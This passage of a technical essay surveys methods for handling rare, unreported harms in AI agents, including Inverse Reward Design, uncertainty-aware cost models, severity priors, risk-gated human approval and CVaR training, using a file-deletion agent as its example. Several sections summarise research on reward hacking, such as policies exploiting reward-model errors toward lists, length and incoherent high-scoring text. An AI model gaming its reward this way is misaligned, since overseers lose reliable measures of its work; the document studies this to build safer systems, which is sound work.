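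Using the old agent as a reference class, a set of comparable cases with a known rate, seems right, but it makes the new agent look about seven times safer than the old one. That is surprisingly favourable, because the old agent would also have produced 167 patients without a reaction 78% of the time. As with the weak storage prior, the cause is the beta distribution that fits the two assumptions, which carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients and puts most of its probability near zero. Stating the average and the upper limit candidly is therefore not enough, because the shape of the prior can add a claim that nobody intended.

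Their case against conservative bounds is stronger. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first child to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 negative results. About one newborn in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for. If the test never gave false alarms, Casey would certainly have it. Her chance of having it is only about 2% if the false alarm rate is set at the rule of three's upper bound, and 5.3% if it is set at one in 14,000, which the researchers considered realistic. Using the cautious bound for the test therefore makes the disease look less likely, which is risky for the child.

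A storage developer could make a similar mistake. Archiving can also cause harm, for example by exposing customer records to outsiders. Suppose the team has seen 10,000 deletions and only 1,000 archiving jobs, all without an accident, and an accident of either kind would mean a loss of 1,000,000 units. The rule of three gives upper bounds on expected loss of 300 units for deletion and 3,000 for archiving. An agent that compares these bounds will choose deletion only because the team has tested archiving less.

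### Inverse Reward Design

The priors so far concern how often a known harm occurs. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead use a prior over what the designer wants. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward for dirt, grass and targets and checks that it works where those occur. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it. A robot that treats the reward as a complete description of what she wants may drive through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward as evidence about what she wants in the situations she had in mind.

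Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that Alice wrote down and $w$ the weights that would express what she really wants. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the robot's behaviour, such as the number of steps on grass, when it follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment. The method assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}, \qquad P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

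Here $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities of all the rewards she could have written add up to 1.

If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever Alice writes. The lava weight therefore affects neither the exponential nor $Z(w)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's uncertainty about lava does not change. By contrast, a regularised linear cost model assigns a weight of about zero to any feature absent from its training data.

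Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful, though. If the prior considers good and bad lava equally likely, the average lava weight is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward drives through as before. The developer has to add either a prior that leans towards harm or a planner that avoids uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the planner. Their robot draws a set of sample weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ from its posterior (the prior after revision) and scores each step of a path by the worst of them:

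$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{t} \min_{i}\; w_i\cdot\phi(s_t),$$

where $\xi$ is a path and $\phi(s_t)$ are the features of the place it reaches at step $t$. This is a worst case over what Alice might have meant, not over how a path might turn out.

The samples have to include the bad possibility. If the prior gives a 1% probability to lava being deadly, ten samples have a 90% chance of missing it, and 100 samples have a 37% chance. The planner also needs a point of comparison, because the zero of a reward is arbitrary. If the robot compares every path with staying at the start, it tends to stay there when it is very unsure. Comparing paths with typical behaviour from training gave the best results, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

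The method was tested in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava.

| Version | What the robot senses |
|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate signal for each terrain, including lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training, but one takes lava for grass and the other takes it for a target |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no signal defined for lava |
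| Classifier | The same numbers, sorted into dirt, grass or target before the robot scores them |

With Inverse Reward Design, the robot reliably avoided lava in the first two versions, and the results with raw observations were similar. The classifier version was much harder for every method because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The researchers either drew Alice's rewards at random or fixed them in advance, and no human designers took part.

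The storage problem is probably even harder, because a missing backup may leave no trace in the log, whereas lava produced unusual readings. The prior must also include a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this would be unlikely if, for example, the robot saw terrain only as colour values and its reward had to be linear in them.

### Asking the designer

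Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually use this uncertainty to decide what to ask. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues built such a method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). In their example, Alice designs a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never picks one in training. Since the assistant's final choice was already correct, the original method cannot infer her preference about overnight flights.

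The new method asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would book an overnight flight for $6 and one that would book a daytime flight for $8. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the second shows she dislikes flying overnight. In tests with simulated answers, agents that asked as few as five small questions like this made better choices in new environments than the original method did.

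Such a question can uncover a harm that the agent never chooses in training, but only if the training environment contains it, so lava that first appears later would be missed. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore asks the questions during deployment. The agent collects the environments it meets into batches, and a person answers questions about each batch before the agent updates its beliefs. In the meantime, a cautious planner limits the damage.

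In a simulated grid, this version found the true reward exactly after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of the batches. Mindermann and colleagues' method, restricted to one environment, came close after about 50 answers but never found it exactly. When Liampas introduced new features with every batch, the agent needed about 40 answers. The answers were again simulated, by a program that knew the true reward.

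### Priors on severity

The storage calculations have assumed that the catastrophe costs 1,000,000 units. A developer who has never seen one does not know that either. Risk analysts often describe large losses with the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss $S$ exceeds $s$ is

$$P(S > s) = \left(\frac{L}{s}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad s \ge L.$$

$L$ is the smallest loss under consideration, and $\alpha$ is the tail exponent. The smaller the exponent, the more common enormous losses are. The mean loss is

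$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\alpha L}{\alpha-1} \quad\text{if } \alpha > 1,$$

and it is infinite if $\alpha$ is 1 or less. Suppose one direct deletion in 50,000 destroys something worth at least 100,000 units.

| Tail exponent | Mean loss | Expected loss per job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150,000 | 3 | Delete |
| 2 | 200,000 | 4 | Delete |
| 1.5 | 300,000 | 6 | Archive |
| 1.1 | 1,100,000 | 22 | Archive |
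| 1 or less | Infinite | Infinite | Archive |

Clean jobs contain no information about the exponent, since only accidents have a size. An estimate from ten accidents would have a standard error of about 32%, so if it came out at 1.5, the true exponent could easily be 1.1 or 2. At a rate of one accident per 50,000 jobs, ten accidents would take about half a million jobs to occur.

*Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) notes that if a prior gives the exponent any chance of being 1 or less, the predicted mean loss is infinite, and it suggests restricting the prior to exponents above 1. That may not be enough, because the mean loss grows so fast near 1 that a prior spread evenly between 1 and 2 still gives an infinite average. The developer has to keep the exponent some distance above 1 or limit the loss.

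Data on comparable losses suggest low exponents. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents, 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking business, and possibly 1 or below for the largest cost overruns in IT projects. Six of the eight banking estimates were below 1, but only two clearly. These figures describe other kinds of loss and depend on which losses companies recorded, but they don't support a prior under which very large losses are negligible.

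### The risk of paralysis

If a loss has an infinite mean, any action with some chance of causing it, however small, has an infinite expected loss. That includes archiving and doing nothing, since an archive could leak and a full disk could stop a hospital's systems. A cautious agent then can't rank its options, because they all have an infinite expected loss.

Economists know this difficulty from the St. Petersburg paradox, which Chen and Wang retell. A lottery pays $2^n$ dollars with probability $2^{-n}$ for every whole number $n$ from 1 upwards. Each possible prize adds 1 dollar to the expected payoff, making it infinite, yet few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring the value of money by its logarithm, which makes the lottery's expected value finite. But a lottery whose prizes grow fast enough still has infinite expected value.

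Very large finite losses cause similar trouble. If a reviewer imagines a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $10^{15}$ units, that adds a million units to a job's expected loss. Another reviewer can outweigh the first by imagining something worse. Whoever imagines the worst loss would then control the agent, regardless of the evidence.

Milder forms of paralysis appear in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their planner would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Some of Liampas's agents stayed near the start because every route to the goal was uncertain. Subtracting the variance of the reward from its average can even make an agent choose a harmful action. An action that certainly loses 100 units scores −100, while one that breaks even on average with a standard deviation of 20, and so a variance of 400, scores −400.

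Capping the possible loss makes the expected loss finite. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that real losses have a ceiling, because a firm can lose no more than it is worth. They estimate the mean with a smooth transformation of the data, but the simplest version counts every loss above the ceiling as equal to it. If the company in the storage example is worth 10,000,000 units, the expected loss from direct deletion is then 11 units per job with a tail exponent of 1, and 22 with an exponent of 0.7. An imagined disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance can add at most 0.01 units.

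The ceiling can matter a great deal, however. If it were 1 billion units, the expected losses would be 20 and 101 units. Chen and Wang warn that such limits can give varying or misleading results. A firm's own value also leaves out harm to its customers. A developer who supplies the same agent to thousands of firms also has to consider that the agent might make the same mistake in all of them.

A broader yardstick comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They compare an agent with two reference values. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is how well things go if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is how well they go if the state of the world has nothing to do with what people want, as if someone had replaced a city with randomly placed blocks. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

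$$V \le V^{\emptyset} - \eta\,(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}).$$

For the storage agent, the full drop from one value to the other would be roughly the value of everything in the store. This is a more reasonable scale than the worst a malicious agent could do, which is usually far worse. But the definition applies to average performance, which a one-in-50,000 chance of losing the whole store barely changes. The definition can help a developer set the scale for severity, but not decide whether a rare risk is acceptable.

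Reference classes can limit the influence of imagination as well. With a Pareto tail, the probability of a loss falls as its size grows, and if the exponent is well above 1, it falls fast enough to make the most extreme losses unimportant. At an exponent of 1.5, losses more than 100 times the minimum contribute 10% of the mean. At 1.1, they contribute 63%, so the developer can't ignore them. People can also disagree about the right class, such as whether a new storage agent's record should start from that of human administrators, older scripts or other AI agents. In the storage example, the difference between a probability of one in 50,000 and one in a million is enough to reverse the decision.

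The agent may not need to settle these questions if it has a reversible default with little downside, such as archiving. In other settings, the default may be dangerous. For example, a robot that stops moving is safe in a corridor but not on a railway crossing.

Asking a person can recover some of the lost savings. If a reliable check of the backup records shows that 98% of folders have another copy, the agent can delete those and archive the rest. This saves an average of 4.9 units per job, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the person wrongly reports a copy for one in ten of the folders that have none, the mistakes cost about 2 units per job, and the check has to cost less than about 2.9 units. The agent should therefore ask whether another copy exists, which a person can look up, rather than whether the deletion is safe.

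## Cost models that report how unsure they are

A developer who sets a prior has to decide in advance how cautious the agent should be in unfamiliar cases. A third remedy is a cost model that estimates its own uncertainty case by case. An ordinary cost model outputs one number, whether its training data contained thousands of similar cases or none. An uncertainty-aware cost model also outputs a second number for how far the first could be wrong. When that second number is high, the agent can take the safer action or ask a person. If it were high for every harm the feedback didn't mention, the agent could avoid those harms without anyone having to list them.

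### Ignorance, disagreement and chance

A score can be uncertain for several reasons, but only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, points to a harm that the feedback left out. For example, more logs could help if no training log shows destroyed records. But when half of all reviewers object to terse summaries and half like them, collecting more reviews won't resolve the disagreement. Randomness in outcomes also remains however much the developer learns. In the storage example, the loss per direct deletion averages 20 units with a standard deviation of about 4,500, and even someone who knows every figure can't predict which deletion will destroy the records.

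*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, uses a standard formula to separate ignorance from the rest. Let $Y$ be a judge's choice between two outputs $X$, and let $\theta$ be the weights of a model that fits the data. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X,\theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X,\theta]\big).$$

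The first term measures how much the predictions of plausible models differ, and the second is the randomness that the models predict. Suppose every model predicts an even split among judges. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.25. If half the models are certain that judges will pick the first output and half are certain that they will pick the second output, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so a developer who looks only at the total can't tell whether the judges or the models disagree.

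### Four constructions

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same task. If $n$ cost models predict $c_1,\dots,c_n$ for a case, the estimate and its uncertainty are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (c_i-\mu)^2}.$$

Training many large networks takes a lot of compute, so developers often share one pretrained model and vary only its last layers or a small set of added weights. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less compute, switches off random parts of a single network and repeats the prediction. Comparison data doesn't set a zero point for the scores, so two models can agree on every comparison while all their scores differ by 5. To prevent this, developers add a training penalty that keeps scores centred on zero.

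A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. It keeps the pretrained features $z$ of each case and treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain:

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{(A,B)} (z_A - z_B)(z_A - z_B)^\top .$$

The sum runs over the training comparisons, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the prior holds the weights near zero. Suppose one feature stands for "destroys the only copy" and no pair of training logs differs in it. With $\lambda = 0.01$, that feature alone gives a destructive job an uncertainty of 10. After 10,000 comparisons that differed only in this feature, the uncertainty would be about 0.01. A linear cost model that gives the harm a weight of zero can therefore show that the zero is a guess. But the 10 comes from the developer's choice of $\lambda$ and does not measure the harm's severity.

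Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each case. The model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts quantiles, the values below which given shares of the scores fall. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) combines several networks that each predict an average and a variance, and it measures uncertainty in two ways. The largest gap between any two networks' scores mainly reflects ignorance, while the largest variance any network predicts also includes randomness. If the training data contain only uneventful jobs, a distributional model will probably predict a narrow range close to zero.

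A novelty detector ignores the score and measures how unlike the training data a case is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network $P$ to reproduce the reward model's internal features $T$ on typical answers. The detector's output is its error,

$$\alpha(x) = \lVert P(x) - T(x) \rVert^2,$$

which should be small for familiar answers and large for strange ones.

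### Calibration on ordinary comparisons

A model is well calibrated if events to which it assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* compared four methods of estimating uncertainty: 20 separate last layers on one network, 8 sets of added weights, Monte Carlo dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. It tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs, using underlying language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

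On the two language models the researchers examined most closely, all four methods were about equally well calibrated. The average gap between predicted and actual preferences was below 0.1, and actual preferences fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 0.01 on average. The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, because methods that reuse a network's fixed features worked much better on a network already trained to score answers.

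Errors about rare harms barely change such averages. If one comparison in 50,000 involves a catastrophe and the model is completely confident and completely wrong about it, the average gap grows by at most 0.00002. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that an ensemble was well calibrated in aggregate, but its epistemic uncertainty correlated only weakly with its actual errors. Using that uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label next worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the networks were too similar, since all of them started from the same pretrained model.

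### Turning uncertainty into caution

The usual rule adds a multiple $k$ of the uncertainty to the predicted cost, or subtracts it from a predicted reward:

$$c_{\text{cautious}} = \mu + k\,u .$$

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a robot explore while a learned model predicts where each action will lead. The method estimates future cost cautiously by adding a multiple of the model's uncertainty about the robot's next state to the cost of each step. When the cost so far plus this estimate reaches a limit, the robot switches to a conservative fallback policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that the robot's expected cost stays within the limit with high probability throughout learning.

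The proof assumes a safe fallback, a model whose error bars contain the truth, and a given cost for each state, with a known maximum. The multiplier grows with that maximum. The designers therefore supply the severity, and the robot is unsure only about which states it will reach. A cost model that has to learn severity from feedback that doesn't mention it has no known maximum.

Developers have used several other rules, such as taking the worst prediction in the ensemble or penalising the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these from one principle. They imagine an adversary who replaces the model's distribution of scores $p$ with a less favourable one $Q$, but who pays a penalty for moving away from $p$. For a cost, the result is

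$$\tilde c = \max_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[c] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\} = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{c/\beta}\big].$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can hardly change $p$, and $\tilde c$ is close to the average cost. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde c$ approaches the worst cost possible under $p$. If $p$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty.

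The adversary is an assumption, though. Hahami and colleagues also start from ordinary averaging over the uncertain reward and get the same formula with the sign reversed, so uncertainty makes an action *more* attractive. A developer therefore has to choose caution, because the mathematics doesn't require it. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they warn that the result is only as informative as the distribution $p$. With five models, the variance estimate alone has a typical error of about 71%.

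### Five models trained on the same silence

Suppose a developer trains five cost models on storage feedback that never mentions destroyed records, then gives them a log in which the agent destroys the only copy. The models predict costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, but the true cost is 1,000,000. The agent will archive only if the estimate is at least 250,000. The last column shows what would happen if the fifth model had learned the true cost from another source.

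| Rule | All five trained on silent data | Fifth model predicts 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.18 | 200,000 |
| Average plus two standard deviations | 0.35 | 1,094,000 |
| Highest prediction | 0.3 | 1,000,000 |

With one informed model, the agent deletes if it uses the average and archives under either of the cautious rules. No reasonable rule helps when all five models are uninformed. The adversary's formula can't exceed 0.3 for any value of $\beta$, because it only shifts weight among the five predictions. Multiplying the standard deviation by about 3 million would reach 250,000, but then a disagreement of 0.01 about the tidiness of a summary would add 30,000 units to a job's cost.

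### When disagreement reveals ignorance

Disagreement is informative when the models fill a gap in the data in different ways. Training each model on its own random resample of the feedback can encourage this. Suppose one comment in a set of 10,000 mentions destroyed records. A resample of the same size, drawn with replacement, has about a 63% chance of containing that comment. With five models, there is an 89% chance that at least one trains on the comment and at least one doesn't, so their scores are likely to differ. If no comment mentions the harm, every resample leaves it out too.

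Differences in the models' random starting weights can also help, but ordinary regularisation removes them by pulling every unused weight to zero. The last-layer ensemble in *RewardUQ* includes a penalty that pulls each layer towards its own starting point, so the layers still differ where the training data give no information. The size of this disagreement depends on the random starting weights. It can suggest that the models had no relevant training data for a case, but not that the case is a catastrophe.

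Reward models that share pretraining make similar guesses where their training data has gaps. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five small language models from different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed on newly generated answers. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed more. The researchers then used the models to pick the best of many candidate summaries, and had a larger reward model compare each pick with the original system's output. It preferred the pick 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used, 87.3% for an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble that didn't.

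Even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors. After a chatbot was trained against them, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries also doubled in length. All the reward models scored these changes as improvements, so disagreement between them did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where a catastrophe that the feedback didn't mention may lie.

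AI judges have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation $\bar\rho$ between judges' errors and converted it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Ten judges built from five open models had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.4. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two. The correlation was 0.60 on pairs from *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the safety dataset with three severity levels. The equivalent number of independent judges measures statistical precision, so it doesn't directly give the chance that all the judges miss a particular harm.

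Mixing providers did little to help, because judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Mixing strong and weak judges worked better for Hossain and colleagues, who raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five open models to six leading ones. A developer who wants disagreement to reveal a missing harm should probably also vary the sources of feedback, for example by training one cost model on incident reports and another on reviewers' comments.

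### Penalising the unfamiliar

A novelty detector can flag a case even when every cost model agrees on it, because it doesn't depend on disagreement. Yu and colleagues tested theirs on best-of-$N$ selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks one. As $N$ grows, the reward model has more chances to pick an answer that it mistakenly scores too highly. They trained the detector only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the last three columns at $N = 512$.

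| Benchmark | Reward model, best $N$ | Reward model | Reward minus novelty | Novelty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented much of the damage. On the two harder benchmarks, however, selection worked best without the reward model, which suggests that the reward model had become misleading and that choosing a typical answer was safer. A more powerful detector tended to do worse because it learned to reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers as well as familiar ones.

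In one example, a long wrong answer that the reward model had ranked first of 1,000 fell to 996th, and a short correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to formatting, since only the correct answer followed the required format. A preference for familiar-looking answers helps if bad answers look strange, as the lava did in Lavaland.

A log of an agent deleting the only copy of the customer records looks ordinary, so its novelty penalty is close to zero. The penalty could even discourage caution, because if nearly all the training logs show direct deletion, a job in which the agent stops to ask about backups is unusual and gets a higher penalty.

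Developers can also keep a policy close to familiar behaviour while training it, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can increase reward hacking. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation, each with a different penalty for departing from the original model. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models and compared the ensemble's scores with accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of reward hacking, which adds up the periods when the score rose more than accuracy did, was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

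The evidence is thin. It comes from three settings on one family of models, and the measure doesn't account for scores rising less than accuracy during most of the training. The stronger settings also strengthened the penalty in the second stage, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of strengthening it in the first. The proposed explanation is that a stronger penalty narrows the range of the model's answers, but the paper's own derivation implies the opposite and the measured range barely changed. The result is not evidence against uncertainty penalties, because the second stage maximised the ensemble's average score without subtracting the disagreement among its members. It does give a reason to test whether staying close to the original model reduces reward hacking, rather than assume it.

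### Weighing the chance of error by its consequences

To decide how carefully to check an action, an agent needs to know the size of the possible loss, even if it has a perfect estimate of the chance of error. Suppose one storage job has a 10% chance of producing a messy report, a loss of 10 units, and another has a one in 50,000 chance of destroying the customer records, a loss of 1,000,000 units. An agent that checks the most uncertain jobs first will start with the report, although the second job has 20 times the expected loss.

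Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe a controller that multiplies the two quantities before each action. It estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the action is wrong and the consequence $\hat c$ if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then chooses the option $m$ with the lowest total

$$J(m) = \gamma_m\,\hat p\,\hat c + \text{cost of } m .$$

The options include acting directly, running an extra check, trying the action in a sandbox, and asking a person to approve it. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma_m$, the share of errors that survive, at 1, 0.42, 0.15 and 0.04 respectively. The available options depend on whether the action is reversible.

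They tested the controller in 20 simulated runs of 120,000 actions each, grouped into tasks of 20 actions. With the same amount of computation, a gate that ranked actions by the probability of error alone let serious harm occur in 14.75% of tasks, compared with 7.02% for CASEL. Ranking actions by $\hat p\,\hat c$ alone lowered the figure to 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL. When the researchers limited CASEL to extra checks, so that it could no longer match its response to how reversible an action was, CASEL's rate of serious harm rose to 15.53%.

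The simulation is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, because its most serious consequences were only about 50 times as bad as its mildest. Even so, the severity estimates mattered a lot, and halving every estimate $\hat c$ raised serious harm from 7.02% to 18.8% of tasks. A cost model trained on feedback that doesn't mention catastrophes could be wrong by far more than a factor of two. Zhang and colleagues avoid that problem by having people set a severity for each tool, based on facts such as whether it can change data and how sensitive the data are. A deletion tool can therefore have a high severity even if no reviewer has ever mentioned a lost database.

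The method's statistical guarantee is also too coarse for such cases. With 40,000 labelled calibration tasks, it could not certify an average loss below about 0.014 per directly executed action. If a loss of 1 means losing the customer records, that limit equals 14,000 units per job, or 700 times the expected loss from direct deletion.

An agent can also stop for reasons unrelated to its confidence. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that it pause whenever a required input is missing, it can't confirm the current state of the system, or nobody has authorised a high-impact step. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios with seven families of models, enforcing such rules blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable. If the blocking rate carried over to the storage agent, the expected loss from direct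 deletion would fall from 20 units per job to about 2.

A rule that forbids permanent deletion until a check has found another copy would stop the dangerous job even when all five cost models predict a loss of 0.3 or less. Somebody still has to write the rule, but they only need to know that deletion is irreversible, not everything a deletion might destroy.

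## Training against the worst outcomes instead of the average

Most objectives for training agents with a cost model use the model's average score. *Safe RLHF*, for example, limits the average cost of the policy's answers. Several newer methods limit or minimise the cost of the worst outcomes instead. This can stop harmless outputs from outweighing a few terrible ones, but developers still rely on learned scores to decide which outcomes are worst.

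### How harmless outputs offset terrible ones

In *Safe RLHF*, harmless answers have costs below zero, so they can offset the costs of harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 9,900 of them have a cost of −2 each. The other 100 can have costs of up to 198 each before the average exceeds a limit of zero. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to average-cost constraints in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*.

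Averages can still lead to good decisions. In the storage example, an agent that used the true average loss would archive. The average misleads when harmless outputs earn credit that corresponds to no real benefit, or when the cost model understates large losses. A developer may also reject a risk that is worth taking on average, because a company that loses its only customer records may not survive long enough to benefit from the savings.

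*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) still constrains the average cost. It leaves the language model unchanged and chooses among its answers by the score $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the learned reward and $c$ the learned cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ is set on sample prompts so that the average cost meets the limit. As in *Safe RLHF*, harm counts the same under this multiplier whether it is spread over many answers or concentrated in one.

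### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst given share of outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it, for a share $\alpha$, as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[C] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q(q)\,dq,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the quantile function, the cost that a share $q$ of outcomes does not exceed. The table compares three agents with the same average cost.

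| Agent | Costs in 100 jobs | Average | CVaR at 10% | CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in every job | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 100 in ten jobs, 0 in the rest | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 1,000 in one job, 0 in the rest | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

CVaR at 10% distinguishes A from B and C, but not B from C, because it averages the worst ten jobs. A developer who cares about the difference between B and C has to average over a smaller share of jobs.

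An equivalent formula, which appears in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026), is easier to use in training:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[C] = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(C-\eta)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. The best threshold is the cost at which the worst share of outcomes begins. For agent C at 1%, that threshold is 0, and dividing the average excess of 10 by 0.01 gives 1,000.

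### Learning from the worst part of each batch

Chaudhary and colleagues brought CVaR into RLHF. Their method generates a batch of $B$ outputs, finds the reward $\hat q$ below which the worst share $\alpha$ falls, and updates the policy using only those outputs. Leaving out a correction for how the outputs were sampled, the update is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i),$$

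where $R_i$ is the reward of output $y_i$. Since $R_i - \hat q$ is never positive, the update makes bad outputs less likely, the worst ones most of all, but does not directly reinforce good ones. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start from a model already trained on good examples, use whole batches at first, and narrow the share gradually.

The tests of the risk-averse method used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which had to complete film reviews positively and continue online comments without toxicity. The method's advantage over ordinary RLHF was largest on the most negative and toxic prompts. Automatic classifiers scored the completions, and some of the outputs show that a policy can score well without making sense. For example, one prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model wrote that the acting was fantastic and scored 0.69, compared with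 −1.50 for ordinary RLHF.

### High-confidence limits on the average

A policy can also meet a limit in training by luck and exceed it in use. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set aside some prompts, train a candidate policy on the rest under a deliberately strict limit, and score the candidate's answers to $m$ held-out prompts. The policy passes if

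$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost in the test, $s$ is the standard deviation, $\tau$ is the limit, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the policy fails, the method returns no policy, and the developer can keep the old one.

By the theorem, the probability that the method returns a policy whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses. This guarantee applies to the learned cost and assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts don't change. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that fix the zero point in *Safe RLHF*, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning.

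With $\delta$ set at 10%, none of 30 trials returned a policy over the limit. The reasoning behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below the 10% target. In another experiment, with one trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while *Safe RLHF* missed the two strictest.

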